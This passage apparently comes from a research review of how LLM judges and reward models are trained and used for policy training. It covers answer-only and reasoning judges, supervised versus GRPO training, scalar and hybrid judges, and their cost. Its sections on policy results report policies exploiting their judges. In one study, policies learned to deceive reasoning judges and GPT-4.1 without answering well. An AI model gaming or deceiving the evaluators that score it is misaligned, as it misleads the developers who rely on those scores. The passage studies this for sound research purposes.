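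A judge's output format also affects how well it distinguishes between responses. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests reward models on research ideas, reports that judges restricted to whole-number ratings often scored both ideas in a pair the same more than 40% to 60% of the time, while reward models with continuous scores did so far less often.

### Answer-only and reasoning judges in creative writing

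*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared two ways of training a judge by comparing the policies later trained with each kind of judge. *Answer-only* judges write just a verdict and learn from a supervised loss. *Reasoning* judges write a trace before the verdict and learn through GRPO. The experiment had four stages, all using Qwen3 models.

1. Build a reference. The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. This reference judge writes only a verdict. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
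2. Train the judges. The reference labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the team used its labels to train judges of both kinds in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.
3. Train the policies. Each policy repeatedly wrote two stories for the same prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice through the direct preference optimization loss. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the team dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.
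4. Rate the policies. The reference compared stories from different points in training, and the team turned the results into Elo ratings.

A learned reference makes this practical because it can evaluate any number of new stories. However, the results show how highly the reference rates the policies' stories, and only indirectly how much people prefer them.

On fixed pairs, GRPO was the best way to train a reasoning judge. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the reference on 60.0% of pairs. It reached 60.7% with STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own traces that end in the right answer, 64.7% with training on traces from a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with GRPO. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO were also more accurate than the answer-only judges at every model size.

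The policies mostly showed the opposite. The table gives the difference between the two policies' highest ratings in each setting. A positive number means the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher rating.

| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
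| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average difference is 126 points, so the reference would pick the better policy's story about 67% of the time. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not the variation between training runs, because each setting had one run per judge.

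Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from the reasoning judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. The largest policy peaked earliest, after about 130 steps, perhaps because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

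More GRPO training can also make a judge more accurate without making it a better source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge had 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

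#### Why the consistency bonus had no effect

The reasoning judges were supposed to earn a bonus for giving the same verdict in both orders of a pair. Every correct output earned 2 instead of 1 if the majority of the judge's sampled verdicts was right in each order. But GRPO compares outputs only within a group, and each group contained one order of one pair, so either all the correct outputs in a group received the bonus or none did.

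The bonus therefore doubles both each reward's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A consistency reward can affect GRPO only if correct outputs in the same group can receive different rewards, for instance because each is paired with a particular output from the other order.

#### Limits of the comparison

The answer-only judges in the study differ from the reasoning judges in both training objective and output format, so the results don't show which difference matters. A reasoning judge trained only with a supervised loss would help separate the two, but the policy comparison didn't include one.

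The reference could also favour the answer-only side, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained with a supervised loss and may share biases or blind spots with the answer-only judges. To check this, Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best policies from two of the settings. This judge chose the story from the policy with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 42% to 63%).

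That result doesn't settle which policy is better, but it suggests that the reference exaggerates the difference. In those two settings, the Elo gaps of 135 and 269 points imply about 60 wins out of 80. Some of the shortfall could come from noise in the second judge's verdicts, which would pull the count towards 40.

A high rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, the best policy trained with an answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line.

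### The opposite result with a different reference

An earlier study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that policies trained with reasoning judges were rated higher than those trained with answer-only judges. The reference was a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. Answer-only judges learned to predict this score with a supervised loss. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference's reasoning traces, then trained with GRPO on a reward that falls as the squared error in the score grows.

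Every policy trained by an answer-only judge eventually exploited it. The judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the reference's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained by reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference, but the researchers read the responses and found that these policies had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. This deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which picks the winner on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons.

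The reasoning judges therefore didn't prevent exploitation. They led the policies to a kind that the reference couldn't detect either.

Most of the reasoning judges' advantage came from supervised training on the reference's traces. The later GRPO stage mainly reduced badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to less than 1%. At 4 billion parameters, reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed with the reference almost as often (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies trained with them exploited them, as had happened with the answer-only judges. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge reached 89.7 when given the reference's own criteria for each request, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3, but its policies exploited it too. Judges with almost equal agreement on fixed responses therefore led to very different policies.

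The two studies differ in many ways, including the task and how the policies were trained. But in both, the policies that scored highest were trained by judges that resembled the reference. The answer-only reference gave higher scores to policies trained by answer-only judges, and the reasoning reference gave higher scores to policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning. This could explain why the two studies' results contradict each other. Testing this explanation would require training both kinds of judge from both kinds of reference and having people compare the resulting policies.

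### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Developers can use both objectives, one after the other. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (August 2026) compared four ways of preparing a medical judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made preference pairs by damaging correct answers in controlled ways, such as changing a number in a clinical calculation, so a formula could determine which response was better.

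The supervised stage used about 48,000 written assessments in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right verdict. The reinforcement-learning stage used about 27,000 pairs and a 0/1 reward, following J1. The table shows accuracy on about 3,000 held-out pairs. The structured tasks are doing clinical calculations and extracting details from medical trial reports.

| Training | Structured tasks (%) | Exam questions (%) | All five tasks (%) |
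|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| Supervised | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 84 | 78 | 81 |

The judge performed worse after reinforcement learning alone than it did with no training. Unreadable verdicts made up less than 4% of its errors, so they can't explain the drop. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the judge needs some knowledge of the field before reinforcement learning can help. After supervised training, reinforcement learning added 5 points on structured tasks but nothing on exam questions.

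J1 reports that reinforcement learning alone improved a judge of the same size, so the failure here may depend on the medical data or the training settings. The supervised stage also added information from a much stronger model, which the judge trained only by reinforcement learning did not get. The experiment covers one base model and measures accuracy on fixed pairs, not the quality of a policy.

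Supervised training before reinforcement learning also helped a judge that can either answer immediately or reason first. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a version trained by reinforcement learning alone with one trained with a supervised loss on its immediate verdict before the same reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, the supervised stage improved the accuracy of the reasoning verdicts by 4.3 points on RewardBench, 4.8 on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench. At 4 billion, it made little difference on RewardBench and RM-Bench but raised JudgeBench accuracy from 55.1% to 69.4%, because the version without it often failed to reach a verdict. The supervised stage used no example reasoning traces, so copying a stronger model's reasoning can't be the only reason supervised training helps.

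### Comparisons that include scalar models

Neither of the policy experiments on answer-only and reasoning judges included scalar models, so the evidence about scalar models comes mainly from fixed pairs. Wang and colleagues trained judges on human critiques and found that scalar models led at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little as they grew to 70 billion. The judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

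Wu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same base model. The judge averaged 84.2% over three benchmarks when it reasoned about every pair, and the scalar model averaged 83.2%. The judge led only on RM-Bench, and the scalar model was 1 to 2 points ahead on the other two. But the judge was trained on 20,000 preference pairs, while the scalar model used about 20 million annotations. Reasoning may therefore reduce the need for labels, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

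Researchers can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change only the model's output. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model that scores generated images. One uses a linear head, and the other uses the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. The linear head predicted people's preferences about 2 points better, but the "Yes" version kept more of the base model's ability to count objects and recognize their positions.

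Part of the 2-point difference may arise because the loss in the "Yes" version applied the sigmoid to the difference between two probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, so the model could never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. Using log-odds instead would remove this limit.

Su and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding training pairs that matched one image with two prompts, only one of which described it correctly. When they used the resulting reward model for reinforcement learning, the image generator followed complex prompts better than it did with a competing reward model trained on six times as many preference pairs. The choice of training pairs can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

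### The cost of a verdict

A scalar model or an answer-only judge produces its output in one pass through the network, while a reasoning judge needs another pass for every token it writes. Wu and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter judge at 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27 seconds for one with reasoning, about 230 times as long.

This adds up in policy training, where the judge has to assess every response the policy writes. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges 32 GPUs, as many as the policy. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, because the pairwise judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt.

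Hybrid judges save time by reasoning only when they are unsure. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to give an immediate verdict and then reconsider it if necessary. Its confidence is the absolute log-odds of its first verdict:

$$c = \left| \log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} \right|$$

If $c$ is at least 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, the judge stops there. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and a final verdict.

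In this design, the judge first learns from preference pairs with a supervised loss, and GRPO then rewards only the reflection and the final verdict. Because GRPO doesn't reward the first verdict directly, that verdict's probability can still serve as a measure of doubt. During GRPO, the developers also force the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in the other, so the judge has to learn to correct a wrong first verdict instead of repeating it.

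| CAMEL's use of reflection | Average accuracy over three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.8 |
| When unsure | 81.1 |
| Always | 82.9 |

Limiting reflection to uncertain cases kept about 70% of the improvement. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues report that one version of RM-R1 generated about 900 tokens per verdict on RewardBench and about 1,100 on RM-Bench.

The judge built by Wu and colleagues reasons only when two signs of doubt are both present: the probabilities of "A" and "B" are close, and too much probability falls on unrelated words. With 8 billion parameters, it averaged 77.6% with immediate verdicts, 84.2% when it always reasoned, and 84.3% as a hybrid that wrote 22.5% fewer tokens. The hybrid skipped reasoning in 39% of cases. It missed only 64 of the 1,523 immediate mistakes that reasoning would have corrected, all cases where it was confidently wrong.

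Reasoning also introduced mistakes. On JudgeBench, it corrected the immediate verdict in 26% of cases but replaced a right verdict with a wrong one in 18%. A perfect rule for choosing between the immediate and reasoned verdicts would reach 90% accuracy. Two judges with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would also give 90% under such a rule, so this figure is a poor guide to what a practical rule could achieve.

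The reduction in tokens is smaller on harder pairs. The hybrid generated 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on the harder JudgeBench. Responses from a single policy are often close in quality, so a hybrid would probably have to reason about more pairs during policy training than on an easy benchmark.
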